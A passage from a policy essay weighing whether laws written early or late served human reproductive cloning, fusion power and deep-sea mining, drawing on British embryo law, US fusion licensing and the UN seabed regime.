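The act's definition of an embryo had a similar flaw. It covered "a live human embryo where fertilisation is complete", but cloned embryos are made without fertilisation. Both mistakes probably came from the drafters' assumption that cloning would always start with an existing embryo. Fertilisation would then already have taken place, and the definition would have caused no trouble. Even the 14-day limit ran from the day sperm and egg were mixed, which doesn't happen in cloning.

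Government lawyers advised in 1997 that a court would interpret the act by its purpose and conclude that it covered cloned embryos. The regulator therefore declared that cloning needed a licence and that it would never license reproductive cloning. The Pro-Life Alliance, which opposed all embryo research, challenged this in court. It hoped to win a ruling that the law did not cover cloning, so that Parliament would have to ban it completely.

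On 15 November 2001 the High Court agreed with the Alliance. The ruling meant that, for the moment, anyone in Britain could clone a human embryo without a licence and try to turn it into a baby. An American company then announced that it had produced the first cloned human embryos (Mayor, 2001, *Human cloning success triggers review of regulations*). A new bill was before the House of Lords on 26 November and became the *Human Reproductive Cloning Act 2001* on 4 December, nineteen days after the ruling. The Act set a penalty of up to ten years in prison for placing in a woman any human embryo "created otherwise than by fertilisation".

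The new wording was better because it did not depend on guessing the next technique. In the debate in Hansard (2001), the minister, Lord Hunt, said the bill deliberately avoided the word "cloning" because it meant different things to different people. Baroness Knight objected that the bill left out animal wombs, artificial wombs and the export of cloned embryos, and that Parliament was rushing to stop one Italian doctor, Severino Antinori. She also said that a former attorney general and a member of the regulator had warned ministers before the case that the 1990 act did not cover cloned embryos. This criticism was more damaging, because ministers could have fixed the definition without rushing.

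The higher courts then decided that the gap had never existed. The Court of Appeal reversed the ruling in January 2002, accepting that this required a somewhat "strained" reading of the act. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, confirmed the result in March 2003. According to a summary of *Regina v Secretary of State for Health ex parte Quintavalle*, it held that the words about fertilisation described when an embryo's protection began, not how the embryo was made.

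The Law Lords read the definition broadly and the cloning clause narrowly. Reading both narrowly would have left cloning free of any control under the 1990 act, while reading both broadly would have made all cloning illegal, including research. Their combination gave the government what it wanted: research under licence and no cloned babies. BioNews' *Never mind the law on cloning* conceded that this looks contradictory but defended it, arguing that Parliament had allowed scientists to create embryos for research and would probably have allowed cloned ones too. The losing side replied, in BioNews' *Shoddy judgement from Law Lords*, that Parliament had known about nucleus replacement in 1990 and had made it a crime. That reply has some force against the narrow reading of the cloning clause, but it is a much weaker argument for letting cloned embryos escape regulation.

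The clause written for cloning therefore did not cover the technique that arrived. The general licensing rule worked, though only after an emergency act and a court case that ran from the summer of 2001 to March 2003. Other countries had similar trouble. Pattinson and Caulfield found that two years after Dolly, Finnish law still defined an embryo as the result of fertilisation, so it may not have covered research cloning. Canada did better in 2004 by defining a human clone as an embryo whose full set of chromosomes comes from a single person, whatever the method.

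### What became possible, and when

For sixteen years after the news of Dolly, the world didn't need a law to prevent a cloned child, because nobody could grow a cloned human embryo for long enough. Greely explains that researchers could fuse the cells, but the result would divide a few times and die. The South Korean scientist Hwang Woo Suk reported stem cells from cloned human embryos in 2004 and 2005, but the work was fraudulent. Clonaid, a company founded by the Raëlian religious movement, said it had produced 14 cloned children by 2004 but allowed no independent tests.

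Shoukhrat Mitalipov's group in Oregon used more than 15,000 monkey eggs, obtained stem cells from cloned monkey embryos in 2007, and in 2013 cloned human embryos and made two lines of stem cells from them. Adding caffeine to the culture medium helped. A year later the group repeated the work with cells from adults, and other laboratories confirmed it. Mitalipov did not try to start a human pregnancy.

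In January 2018 Qiang Sun, Zhen Liu and their colleagues in China announced the first monkeys cloned by the Dolly method. About 80 cloned embryos led to six pregnancies and two live births. If human cloning went equally badly, a doctor would need dozens of eggs and several women willing to risk losing a pregnancy to produce one baby, whose health nobody could guarantee. Two births are too few for a reliable estimate of the success rate, but the experiment showed that cloning a primate is possible and that it was far less safe than IVF.

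### Why is there no known cloned child?

As of February 2020, Greely knew of no cloned baby, and of nobody who had tried to make one since it became possible to clone human embryos. He was most surprised that nobody had even announced a plan to try, because several people had done so just after Dolly.

Greely argues against the obvious explanation, that the bans worked, mainly because many countries never passed one. Pattinson and Caulfield examined thirty countries in 2004 and found seven without national legislation, including the United States, China and India. Oregon, where Mitalipov worked, had no cloning law of any kind. The timing is also hard to explain by the bans. People announced plans to clone children when the laws were new or on their way, and later stopped, although the laws had hardly changed.

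But a country without a statute may still have ways to stop a cloner. China had ministerial regulations against reproductive cloning, and India had guidelines. In 1998 the US Food and Drug Administration wrote to research institutions, claiming authority over cloning and saying it would refuse permission. The New Atlantis says the letter led to nothing, but Greely reports that the agency later stopped the Raëlians' laboratory in West Virginia. Clonaid then moved to the Bahamas. Regulators can obstruct a known group without a law that mentions cloning, but they can't do much if the group leaves the country.

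Danger and difficulty explain the absence of human cloning better than the bans do. They account for it up to 2013 even without the bans, and they would still deter a competent doctor with a reputation to lose. Greely doubts that they fully explain it, because ambitious scientists do take such risks.

Demand is harder to judge. Greely points out that there are still bereaved parents and self-regarding billionaires who might want clones, and companies earn a modest income cloning pets, livestock and polo ponies. Yet most people who want a child can have one more easily. A clone of a dead child would also be a different person, which Greely would like to think the public has understood, but doubts.

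Competition from reprogrammed adult cells probably mattered less directly. In 2006 Shinya Yamanaka turned ordinary mouse cells into something very like embryonic stem cells, and he and James Thomson did the same with human cells a year later. The method needs no eggs or embryos. It doesn't help anyone who wants a cloned child, but it removed much of the medical reason to practise cloning human embryos, and so presumably reduced the number of people who know how to do it.

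Cloning a child was most likely impossible until 2013 and has been dangerous, difficult and little wanted since. The bans may have discouraged some of the few people who were willing and able to try. Nobody can say how many, and this kind of uncertainty usually makes it hard to tell successful restraint from a failed forecast. Pattinson and Kind expect strong political pressure to lift the bans if cloning ever becomes as safe as IVF, which would test the bans more than anything has so far.

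### The gene-edited births of 2018

Ten months after the report of the cloned monkeys, the public learned that another Chinese scientist, He Jiankui, had altered the DNA of human embryos and that two babies had been born from them. A third was born some months later. He had used CRISPR, a tool for cutting DNA at a chosen place, which Jennifer Doudna, Emmanuelle Charpentier and their colleagues had described in 2012. At the end of 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison for illegal medical practice.

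He Jiankui's embryo editing is useful evidence about cloning, because by 2018 scientists in China had shown that they could do either. Chinese regulations forbade reproductive cloning, and He went to prison for the editing, but only the editing took place. One plausible reason is that editing was much easier. It can start with ordinary IVF embryos, whereas cloning requires first making an embryo by a method that usually fails. Editing was also more glamorous. Greely asks why anyone would settle for a copy of a living person when they could try for an improved version.

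This is only one case, and He Jiankui might have broken a cloning rule just as readily if cloning had interested him. Still, it makes it hard to believe that prohibition alone has prevented the birth of cloned children. Punishing someone who breaks a ban can also deter others. Greely thinks the prison sentence may have frightened off some imitators, or at least made them choose their country more carefully.

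### What did the bans cost stem-cell research?

In 1997 people feared that a hasty ban on cloned babies would also stop valuable medical research, and research cloning was in fact not permitted in 17 of the thirty countries that Pattinson and Caulfield studied. But some of the most important restrictions were older than Dolly. In 1995 Congress had barred federal money for creating or destroying embryos in research, and after Dolly it only changed the wording to mention the new technique. Those limits came from the long American argument over embryos and would have existed without the cloning scare.

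Legal permission alone did not bring success either. Britain licensed its first research cloning in 2004, but the breakthrough came nine years later in the United States, where the federal government would not fund such work. This suggests that biology held the field back more than law did, although better funding might have solved the biological problem sooner. By 2013 researchers were already using reprogrammed cells for much of what cloned embryos had been meant to do, so patients probably lost less than researchers had feared. Legislators in 1997 deserve little credit for this, because they could not have known that an alternative would appear.

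Rules on paying for eggs also limited cloning research. California had committed $3 billion to stem-cell research, including cloning, but did not allow researchers to pay women for eggs beyond their expenses. Mitalipov's laboratory had paid up to $5,000, so publicly funded laboratories in California could not use its cell lines.

### Later uses of the cloning rules

Several cloning laws also restricted heritable genetic changes, which proved useful. Israel's 1999 law put a five-year ban on creating children by cloning or from eggs or sperm with permanent genetic changes. In Australia, New South Wales made heritable changes to the human genome an offence in its *Human Cloning for Reproduction and Other Prohibited Practices Act 2003*. Legislators were mainly worried about cloning, but because both laws came well before CRISPR, they had a rule in place for gene editing before anyone could do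 it easily.

Britain got the most use out of its preparations. In 2008 Parliament amended the 1990 act to cover all human embryos, however they were created, and to allow only "permitted" eggs and embryos in treatment. *Germline Genetic Modification and Identity* describes how this framework then accommodated mitochondrial replacement, in which doctors move the nuclear DNA of a mother with faulty mitochondria into a healthy donor's egg or embryo. The technique draws on nuclear transfer but produces no clone. In 2015, after 17 years of debate by the count in *Research into Policy* (Craven, Herbert and colleagues, 2015), Britain became the first country to legislate for the technique, and the regulator approved the first application in 2017. The regulator was created because of IVF, and the cloning scare only improved the law it worked under.

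Even the improved law has run into the same problem with embryo models, which are structures that closely resemble early embryos and that scientists can now grow from stem cells, often reprogrammed skin cells. Jackson reported in 2024 that the regulator was assuming that these models are not embryos in law. Researchers therefore need no licence and have no 14-day limit. That is part of the models' appeal, because nobody can observe the third and fourth weeks of development in a real embryo. Placing a model in a woman's womb would be grossly unethical, but on Jackson's reading it would not be illegal.

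This time ministers would not need an emergency act, because the amended law, unlike the 1990 text, lets them extend the definition of an embryo by regulation. They had not used this power when Jackson wrote, and there was good reason for caution. The power is all or nothing, so using it would force every laboratory working on embryo models to stop and apply for a licence under rules designed for real embryos. Meanwhile, researchers and others were drawing up a voluntary code, much as a voluntary body had supervised IVF in the 1980s before Parliament was ready to act.

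## What was prepared for fusion power, and did waiting to write the rules help?

American officials handled fusion power in almost the opposite way to how British legislators had handled cloning. From the 1970s they planned in detail how to build it, but they did not write rules for it until private companies were raising billions of dollars to build it.

### How a fusion machine works

A fusion machine releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei into heavier ones. The usual fuel is a mixture of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. Nuclei repel each other, so the fuel must be heated to around 100 million degrees Celsius before they collide hard enough to fuse. At that temperature it is a plasma, a gas of charged particles that no solid container could hold. A tokamak holds the plasma with magnets inside a doughnut-shaped chamber. Laser machines crush a pellet of fuel so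 fast that it fuses before it can fly apart. Engineers measure progress by a ratio called Q, the fusion energy released divided by the energy used to heat the plasma. Break-even is Q = 1, but a power plant needs a much higher value because it also loses energy making electricity and uses more to run its equipment.

Fusion's hazards differ from those of fission. A fission reactor splits uranium atoms in a self-sustaining chain reaction, and its fuel stays so hot after shutdown that it needs emergency cooling. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Regulatory Framework for Fusion Machines* (2026), the proposed US rule, fusion stops by itself if the operators lose control of the plasma, and the leftover heat should not require an emergency cooling system. The main dangers of fusion are tritium, which is radioactive and seeps into structural materials, and neutrons, which gradually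 make the machine radioactive. ITER, the international tokamak under construction in southern France, may hold up to 4,000 grams of tritium, or about 40 million curies. Companies have told the commission that their plants would hold 5 to 10 million curies.

### Fifty years of forecasts

In 1976 federal planners calculated that a demonstration plant could be supplying the grid by 2000 if the government built a series of test facilities on time. Congress adopted that goal in the *Magnetic Fusion Energy Engineering Act of 1980*, along with the goal of an engineering test machine by 1990. Lawmakers declared that a shortage of money, not technical barriers, was limiting progress, and that the budget would have to double within seven years. Physics Today reported in 1980 that the Department of Energy had opposed an earlier version of the bill, which set a 1987 deadline for a test facility, as unrealistically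 ambitious.

The money didn't come. By 1983 the department had not sent Congress the management plan that the act required and blamed limited funding, according to Congress's audit office, the GAO (1983). In 1990 an official panel moved the target date for the demonstration plant to 2025. According to Dean (2004), *Historical Perspective on the United States Fusion Program*, the panel assumed that annual funding would rise from $318 million to $620 million by 1996. Congress provided $244 million that year. It then ordered the department to close the largest American tokamak and to leave the ITER collaboration, which the country later rejoined. Both target years have passed, and nobody has built a demonstration plant.

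Dean, whose organisation promotes fusion, puts much of the blame on the budget cuts. The forecasts depended on money that never arrived, so nobody can say whether they would otherwise have come true. But projects that got their money were late too. The builders of the National Ignition Facility, a multi-billion-dollar laser in California, hoped to ignite a fuel pellet in about 2010 but did not succeed until December 2022. It is the only machine that has achieved net fusion energy so far, and only if you count the laser energy that reached the target rather than the far larger amount of electricity that the lasers used. Shankland (2026), in *Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy*, expects his own company to achieve net energy too.

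ITER, whose design work grew out of a 1985 summit between Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev, has been delayed repeatedly. A timeline in Physics World's *ITER fusion reactor hit by massive decade-long delay and €5bn price hike* shows the date for the first plasma moving from 2016 to 2019, then to 2020 and 2025. In 2024 the managers dropped that milestone and announced that research would start in 2034. ITER (2024) presented the delay as smaller than it sounds, because the 2025 plasma would have been a brief test with little scientific value, and experiments with deuterium and tritium would move only from 2035 to 2039. Those experiments are the purpose of the machine, so four years is the fairer measure of the 2024 delay, but it followed nine years of earlier delays.

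Construction has gone better recently. In November 2026, workers installed the seventh of the reactor chamber's nine sections. Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026) put the project about six months ahead of its 2024 schedule, with the last two sections due by mid-2027.

The best-funded private developer, Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS), has given much earlier dates. According to World Nuclear News' *Commonwealth Fusion Systems raises a further USD1 billion* (2026), the company has raised $4 billion, about 30% of all capital invested in the fusion industry. It is finishing SPARC, a tokamak much smaller than ITER, and predicts that it will reach a Q above 10. The company then plans to build ARC, a 400-megawatt plant in Virginia that would supply the grid in the early 2030s. Dina (2026), in *Fusion's best-funded bet raised another $1bn*, attributes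 investors' new interest to AI's demand for electricity. These dates are based on more hardware than the promise of 1980 was. But the date for ARC depends on results from SPARC, which was still being assembled in August 2026, and a company that needs investors has good reason to sound optimistic.

### From a claim of jurisdiction to a proposed rule

For decades the United States had no dedicated rules for commercial fusion. In 2009 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American reactors, asserted jurisdiction over any commercial fusion device that was significant for national security or could affect public health. It told its staff to wait until commercial use was more predictable before spending much on a regulatory framework.

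This approach took little effort to set up and almost none to maintain, and it warned developers that they would face a regulator. But it had no clear trigger, meaning an observable event that brings a prepared measure into force. Officials could have argued for years about whether fusion had become "more predictable". Congress eventually forced a decision with a 2019 law that required a regulatory framework for advanced reactors, including fusion, by the end of 2027.

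In January 2023 the staff gave the commission three options:

- Regulate fusion machines as "utilization facilities", the legal category for reactors, and apply the requirements for fission plants.
- Regulate them under the existing rules for byproduct material, a category that includes most tritium and material that particle accelerators have made radioactive.
- Start with the byproduct rules, then write criteria for deciding which designs should move to the reactor rules.

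The commission chose the byproduct rules on 13 April 2023. Congress reinforced the choice in July 2024 with the ADVANCE Act, which counts radioactive material from a fusion machine as byproduct material. The commission published its proposed rule on 26 February 2026 and took comments until 27 May. The final rule is due by 31 December 2027.

Byproduct licences already cover uses from portable gauges to large industrial irradiators. Under the proposal, an applicant would describe the machine, its operating and emergency procedures, and the people responsible for radiation safety. It would also explain how it trains staff, maintains equipment and tracks its radioactive material. It would need an emergency plan for the surrounding area only if an accident could expose someone off the site to more than 1 rem (10 millisieverts), which is less than the average American receives in two years. Some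 applicants would also have to set aside money for dismantling the plant.

A reactor licence would have covered the design, construction and operation of the whole plant, while a byproduct licence mainly covers the radioactive material. The commission normally prepares a full environmental impact statement for a reactor. A fusion applicant would submit an environmental report, and the commission would prepare a full statement only if circumstances called for one.

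Licensing fusion machines as reactors would also have kept the decision with the federal government. States cannot license reactors, but many can license byproduct material under agreements with the commission. Tennessee, one of these states, put its own fusion rules into force on 9 June 2026, according to World Nuclear News' *Tennessee becomes first US state to set up fusion regulations* (2026). On 31 August it announced a licence for Type One Energy, which plans to build a prototype and then a 400-megawatt plant, with the plant in full operation by 2034. Nuclear Newswire's *Tennessee issues commercial fusion license to Type One Energy* (2026) calls it the first state licence since the federal proposal. The company could therefore break ground before the federal rule was final.

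Britain made a similar decision slightly earlier, in 2022, when the government chose to leave fusion with the Health and Safety Executive and the Environment Agency. Both already oversaw the Joint European Torus, a large experimental tokamak near Oxford. Parliament confirmed in the Energy Act 2023 that a fusion plant does not need the nuclear site licence required of a fission plant. The British system is simpler for developers than the American one, which has federal and state regulators. But it may be harder to reverse, because ministers would probably need a new law to bring an unexpectedly dangerous design under nuclear licensing.

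### Was it right to wait?

The main argument for waiting is that the industry changed so much. In 1980 Congress had in mind a government programme leading to one demonstration plant. By the time of the 2026 proposal, the United States had 29 fusion companies, and the designs under development included tokamaks, stellarators (which confine the plasma with twisted magnetic fields) and several other types, some using fuels without tritium. Officials writing a rule in 1980 would probably have copied the rules for fission, the only kind of nuclear power station they knew. They could easily have guessed the wrong technique, as the drafters of Britain's 1990 clause on cloning did. Nobody can be sure what a 1980 fusion rule would have contained, but governments did write a law for deep-sea mining decades early, and its record can be compared with fusion's.

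Waiting may have discouraged investors, but the evidence of a large effect is weak. Until April 2023 an American developer could not know whether it would face reactor licensing, which could have made a project take years longer and cost much more. Yet CFS raised $1.8 billion in 2021, when the question was still open, and only $1 billion in its 2026 round, when it was mostly settled. Smaller companies may have suffered more, and there would be little record of a company that never found its first investor.

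The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's own figures don't show whether waiting to write the rules helped. Its *Draft Regulatory Analysis for the Proposed Rule* (2026) estimates a net benefit of only about $1.38 million from the new rule, but the comparison is with keeping the existing byproduct rules. The estimate therefore leaves out whatever developers saved when the commission rejected reactor licensing, which was probably much more.

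A regulator that waits for an industry to form will also face its lobbyists. There were few private fusion companies in 1980, but by 2023 there were dozens, and their trade body, the Fusion Industry Association, had pressed for the byproduct route. The commission calls its proposal "a deregulatory action of high interest for stakeholders", which will not ease any suspicion that the industry got what it wanted. But the lighter route has a sound basis in physics, because a fusion machine cannot have a runaway chain reaction. States have also regulated laboratory fusion machines safely for more than 25 years, although those machines were much smaller than a power plant.

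The more serious criticism is that the proposal leaves difficult questions for later. It covers "near-term" machines, which the commission defines by features such as the absence of fissile material and low expected doses from accidents. If a design has hazards that nobody foresaw, the commission would add conditions to its licence. The commission acknowledges that it doesn't yet know enough to determine which radioactive products the neutrons will create, so it would decide case by case whether some of them need extra security. Nobody knows how accurately operators can calculate their stocks of radioactive material, either.

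Fusion also raises concerns about weapons, because tritium has uses in nuclear weapons and a fusion machine's neutrons could turn uranium into plutonium. The commission relies on existing export controls for tritium, and on international safeguards that would apply once somebody used the machine to irradiate nuclear material. That may be enough if the operator is honest, but a dishonest operator would not report the irradiation. Supporters of the mixed option can fairly object that its criteria would have settled in advance some questions that the commission now leaves to individual licences.

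The rules are late only in comparison with the old forecasts. Nobody has run a fusion power plant, so the commission is still preparing for a technology that has not arrived, but it knows far more about the likely designs than it could have in 1980. It could wait because general rules for radioactive material already existed, and regulators could adapt them. Britain's general licensing of embryo research similarly provided a basis for regulating cloning. Without such rules, waiting would have been much riskier.

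### What kept its value through the delay

Research was the expensive part of preparing for fusion. The GAO estimated that the US government had spent over $2.25 billion by 1980, and Senator Bennett Johnston told a 1993 U.S. Senate hearing that it had spent almost $10 billion on magnetic fusion. The spending produced no electricity for the grid, but it helped create plasma physics as a separate branch of science. Nuclear News (2002) reported that the fusion power produced in laboratories had risen 100 million-fold in twenty years, to more than 10 megawatts. The theories and computer models behind that progress stayed useful when the energy programme stalled, because they apply to many designs and do not depend on when a plant opens.

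Trained people were also valuable, but they were easier to lose. The chief executive and the chief science officer of CFS both worked on Alcator C-Mod, a tokamak that ran for more than two decades at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Shankland's *How the Alcator C-Mod tokamak blazed the CFS trail to fusion power* (2026) describes how researchers used its last day of operation, 30 September 2016, to set a record for plasma pressure that still stands. Fusion power rises with the square of the pressure, so a machine running at twice the pressure needs a quarter of the plasma volume to produce the same power. CFS based its compact machines on this principle.

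That is the company's own account, and companies have reason to claim a distinguished history, but the founders' link to C-Mod is documented. The timing also helped, because they started CFS in 2018, less than two years after C-Mod closed. After a twenty-year gap, the published results would still have been available, but many of the people who knew how to run such a machine would have retired or moved to other work.

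Materials research did less well. The 1980 act required the department to study the materials a fusion machine would need. By 1997, according to Dean, a presidential panel was complaining that the budget left no room for significant American work on low-activation materials, which become less radioactive under neutron bombardment. The commission is now uncertain about radioactive products partly because designs vary, but more materials research would probably have reduced that uncertainty. The research would have helped both engineers and regulators, whichever design succeeded.

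ITER is the most expensive of these preparations and the hardest to judge. Its estimated cost was around €15 billion in 2010, and Voltgrid News now puts it at €22 billion. In return, governments have a lasting organisation, founded by treaty in 2006, that has survived a damning review of its management in 2014 and the disruption of the pandemic. Euronews reported in *Europe has cut ties with Russia* (2026) that Russia still takes part despite European sanctions. It probably helps that members supply parts of the machine as well as money, so one member's departure would harm them all.

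The same commitments make it hard to change course. ITER's engineers completed the detailed design in 2010, before manufacturers could supply enough of the newer superconductors that let CFS put a stronger magnetic field in a smaller machine. If SPARC performs as predicted, it will show years before 2039 that a plasma can supply most of its own heat, which is one of the main things governments are building ITER to test. ITER would still be useful for studying much longer runs, planned at 1,000 seconds each, and for learning how to build at power-station scale. If SPARC disappoints, governments will be glad they kept paying for ITER.

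## What happened to the law written early for deep-sea mining?

American officials waited for a fusion industry before writing its rules, but diplomats wrote detailed rules for deep-sea mining before that industry existed, finishing them in 1982. As of early December 2026, nobody has mined the international seabed commercially.

### The nodules and the expected boom

The diplomats were mainly interested in polymetallic nodules, dark lumps about the size of a potato that lie loose or half-buried on the deep ocean floor. HMS Challenger found the first in 1873. They contain manganese, nickel, copper and cobalt, and grow only a few millimetres in a million years. Mining companies are most interested in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, a stretch of international seabed between Hawaii and Mexico, under more than four kilometres of water. A mining vehicle would crawl along the bottom, suck up the nodules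 with the top layer of mud, and send them up a pipe to a ship.

In 1965 the American engineer John Mero published a book arguing that deep-sea mining would soon be profitable. Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the United Nations, used Mero's figures in a speech to the General Assembly on 1 November 1967. He said that the nodules on the Pacific seabed held enough copper for 6,000 years and enough nickel for 150,000 years at the 1960 rate of consumption. He feared that rich countries would divide the seabed among themselves and put weapons on it, so he proposed an international agency to hold it for everyone. He estimated that if the agency started work in 1970, it could take in about $6 billion a year by 1975.

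Mero's tonnages counted all the metal, whether or not anyone could raise it at a profit. Pardo's income estimate assumed that national control of the seabed would end close to shore, but coastal states later claimed the resources out to 200 nautical miles, including most of the offshore oil. The promise of wealth still appealed to many developing countries. In 1970 the General Assembly voted 108 to none, with 14 abstentions, to declare the deep seabed the common heritage of mankind. A conference to write a full treaty on the law of the sea opened in 1973.

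### The Hughes Glomar Explorer

The most conspicuous sign that mining was about to begin was a CIA cover story. In the early 1970s the billionaire Howard Hughes appeared to be building a huge ship, the Hughes Glomar Explorer, to collect nodules. The CIA was paying for it, to raise a Soviet submarine that had sunk in the Pacific in 1968. Mining was a good cover because it explained why a ship would need to lower heavy equipment five kilometres and stay in one place for weeks. In the summer of 1974 the crew lifted part of the submarine, but the rest broke off and fell back.

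American newspapers and broadcasters exposed the operation in March 1975, just as delegates were meeting in Geneva to negotiate the treaty. The delegates kept drafting mining rules for seven more years. It is hard to say how much the ship had misled them, because Pardo's speech and the 1970 declaration came before it sailed, and real companies were also trying to mine the seabed. One consortium raised several hundred tonnes of nodules from the Pacific in 1978, and another leased the Glomar Explorer to test mining equipment. The hoax probably made the industry look a few years closer than it was, but most of the error came from people who sincerely expected metal prices to keep rising.

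### What Part XI required

The conference adopted the Convention on the Law of the Sea in April 1982. Its Part XI covers "the Area", the seabed beyond any country's jurisdiction. No state may claim any of the Area, and mining there must benefit humankind as a whole. This principle depended less on forecasts than the other provisions did, though it was much easier to agree on while nobody had a mine there. A new International Seabed Authority would issue the contracts and share out the proceeds.

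The Authority would also have its own mining company, the Enterprise. A private applicant would have to survey two sites of equal estimated value, and the Authority would keep one for the Enterprise or for developing countries. Member states would finance the Enterprise's first mine, half through interest-free loans and half by guaranteeing its debts. Each private contractor would owe a fixed fee of $1 million a year from the start of its contract. These terms made sense only if mining would soon be very profitable.

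The production limits relied on a more exact forecast. Countries that mined nickel, copper and cobalt on land, Canada and Zaire among them, feared that the seabed would flood their markets. Article 151 therefore capped the nickel that seabed miners could produce, for a period that would run until about twenty years after mining began. If mining started in year *s*, the ceiling for a later year *t* was

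[C(*s* − 1) − C(*s* − 6)] + 0.6 × [C(*t*) − C(*s* − 1)]

where C is the world's yearly nickel consumption, read off a trend line fitted to the previous fifteen years. Seabed miners could have all the growth in demand from the five years before mining started, plus 60% of the growth after that. Suppose consumption began at 700,000 tonnes and grew by 3% a year. The ceiling would be about 126,000 tonnes in the first year of mining and 299,000 tonnes ten years later, with 38,000 tonnes of it reserved for the Enterprise. If demand grew by less than 3% a year, the formula generally used 3% anyway. The drafters had put a guess about the nickel market into a treaty that was very hard to amend.

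The rules on technology were based on the assumption that a few Western companies would control the equipment and refuse to sell it. If the Enterprise could not buy mining technology on the open market, a contractor had to make its own available to the Enterprise on fair commercial terms. This duty would end ten years after the Enterprise began production.

### Why the United States refused

In July 1982 President Reagan announced that the United States would not sign the Convention. He objected to the production limits, the compulsory transfer of technology, and a voting system that gave the United States too little influence. He also objected to a review conference, due fifteen years after mining began, that could change the rules for every member without each one's consent. He accepted most of the rest of the Convention, including its rules on navigation. Britain and West Germany did not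 sign either.

The United States had earlier been less hostile. In 1976 Secretary of State Henry Kissinger offered to help finance the Enterprise and to accept temporary production limits. The reversal was due partly to the change of president and partly to the bargain itself, which asked the countries with mining companies to make immediate concessions in return for benefits that would come later, if at all.

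The United States already had an alternative in the Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act of 1980, which lets the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) license American companies to explore and mine in international waters. Congress meant the act to last only until an acceptable treaty came into force, and barred commercial mining until 1988. In 1984 NOAA issued exploration licences to four consortia.

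Metal prices slumped in the 1980s, and most companies lost interest. From 1988 American companies could have applied to mine under a law with no Enterprise, no production ceiling and no forced sale of technology, but none did. This is some evidence against the complaint that Part XI killed the industry. Banks might have refused to finance a mine whose ownership most of the world disputed, but if nodules had been as profitable as Pardo and Mero expected, somebody would probably have tried.

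### The 1994 agreement

By the early 1990s the Convention was close to the sixty ratifications it needed, almost all of them from developing countries. It was about to come into force without the states that had the money and the mining companies. Governments negotiated a second treaty, which the General Assembly adopted on 28 July 1994, less than four months before the Convention took effect. Officially it "implements" Part XI. In practice it overrides it:

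- The production limits no longer apply. Ordinary trade rules do, along with restrictions on subsidies.
- Contractors have no duty to hand over technology. The Enterprise must buy it on the open market or get it through joint ventures.
- Members need not pay for an Enterprise mine, and the Authority's secretariat does the work of the Enterprise until it can start with a joint venture.
- The $1 million annual fee is gone.
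- Groups of states with special interests, such as the largest consumers of the metals, can block decisions in the Authority's 36-member Council.
- The review conference can no longer impose amendments.

The negotiators also decided that the Authority should grow only as it was needed. This would have been sensible in 1982 too, but by 1994 the negotiators knew that the mining boom had not come.

The United States signed the new agreement, but the Senate has never consented to either treaty. The economic detail has been gone for more than thirty years, so it can't fully explain why the United States hasn't joined. Members elected Italy to the Council in July 2026 on the understanding that Italy would give up its seat if the United States joined.

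### The Authority without an industry

The Authority opened in Kingston, Jamaica, in 1994 and spent its first decades on exploration. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026), it adopted exploration rules for nodules in 2000, for metal-rich sulphides around hot springs on the seabed in 2010, and for cobalt-rich crusts on undersea mountains in 2012. Delegates in the 1970s had thought almost entirely about nodules, so the Authority's general power to make rules proved more useful than their provisions on nickel.

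By July 2026, the Authority had issued 31 exploration contracts to 21 contractors, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Nations Meeting in Jamaica Urged to Maintain Deep-Sea Mining Moratorium* (2026). Under these contracts, a contractor may survey its area and test equipment but not mine commercially. A private company also needs a member state to sponsor it and take responsibility for supervising it.

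The Authority costs little to run for a body with 172 member states and the European Union. Its approved budget for 2027 and 2028 is $30.7 million, about $15 million a year, and less than $800,000 of the total goes to the Enterprise. Even so, 49 members are at least two years behind on their contributions, and six of those have never paid anything.

Two of the bodies in the original design are still unfinished. The Enterprise has an interim director-general, who says it has taken part in joint ventures for exploration, but it has no mine and is not yet fully independent. The Economic Planning Commission, which is supposed to help compensate developing countries that lose income from mining on land, has no members because the Council again failed in July 2026 to agree on how to elect them. The concern behind the old production limits remains. Oceans North, a conservation group, cited a model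 in which mining on land would lose $1.9 billion in a peak year of seabed production, far more than the Authority would earn.

### Nauru and the two-year clock

The 1994 negotiators also added a provision that later caused a lot of trouble. If a member state says a company it sponsors intends to apply to mine, the Council must finish the mining rules within two years. If the Council misses the deadline and somebody has applied, it must still "consider and provisionally approve" the application under the Convention and whatever rules exist.

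This was a clear trigger, and it spared the Authority from writing mining rules in the 1990s that it would have had to rewrite. It also protected would-be miners if the Council never finished the rules. But one state could activate it by declaring one company's plans, without anyone having to show that the science was ready, that the equipment worked or that the Authority had inspectors.

Nauru, a Pacific island state of about 12,000 people, started the two-year period in the summer of 2021. It sponsors Nauru Ocean Resources Inc. (NORI), a subsidiary of the Canadian firm The Metals Company. The Council missed the deadline of 9 July 2023, then missed the 2025 target it set itself. NORI had not applied to mine when the two years ran out, so the Council never had to settle whether "consider and provisionally approve" obliges it to approve an application. Many states think it could still refuse.

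The deadline did speed up the work. In 2024 the Council had all the draft rules in a single text for the first time. IISD's *ISA Council to Engage in Intersessional Work on Deep Sea Mining Code* reports that delegates finished a second reading of its 107 regulations in July 2025, though many disputed passages were still in brackets. At the July 2026 meeting they were still arguing about environmental limits, liability, inspections and how to share the money. RIFS's *How to Govern the Deep Ocean?* (2026), an article by researchers at a Potsdam institute that has followed the talks for over ten years, calls the code a "work in progress". The Council next meets in March 2027.

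Nauru's delegates, who now call their country Naoero, complained in July that "a process that outlasts its own purpose delivers nothing to no one". They have a point about contractors, many of which are spending much less on exploration than they had planned and blame the missing rules. But the delay suits the 46 countries that want a moratorium or a precautionary pause. A two-year limit could not resolve their disagreement with Nauru about whether mining should happen at all.

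### Back to the 1980 act

In March 2025, The Metals Company announced that its American subsidiary would apply to the United States instead. On 24 April, President Trump ordered agencies to speed up permits for seabed mining, including in international waters. The 1980 act became the quickest legal route to a mine, though Congress had passed it as a stopgap and companies had barely used it for decades.

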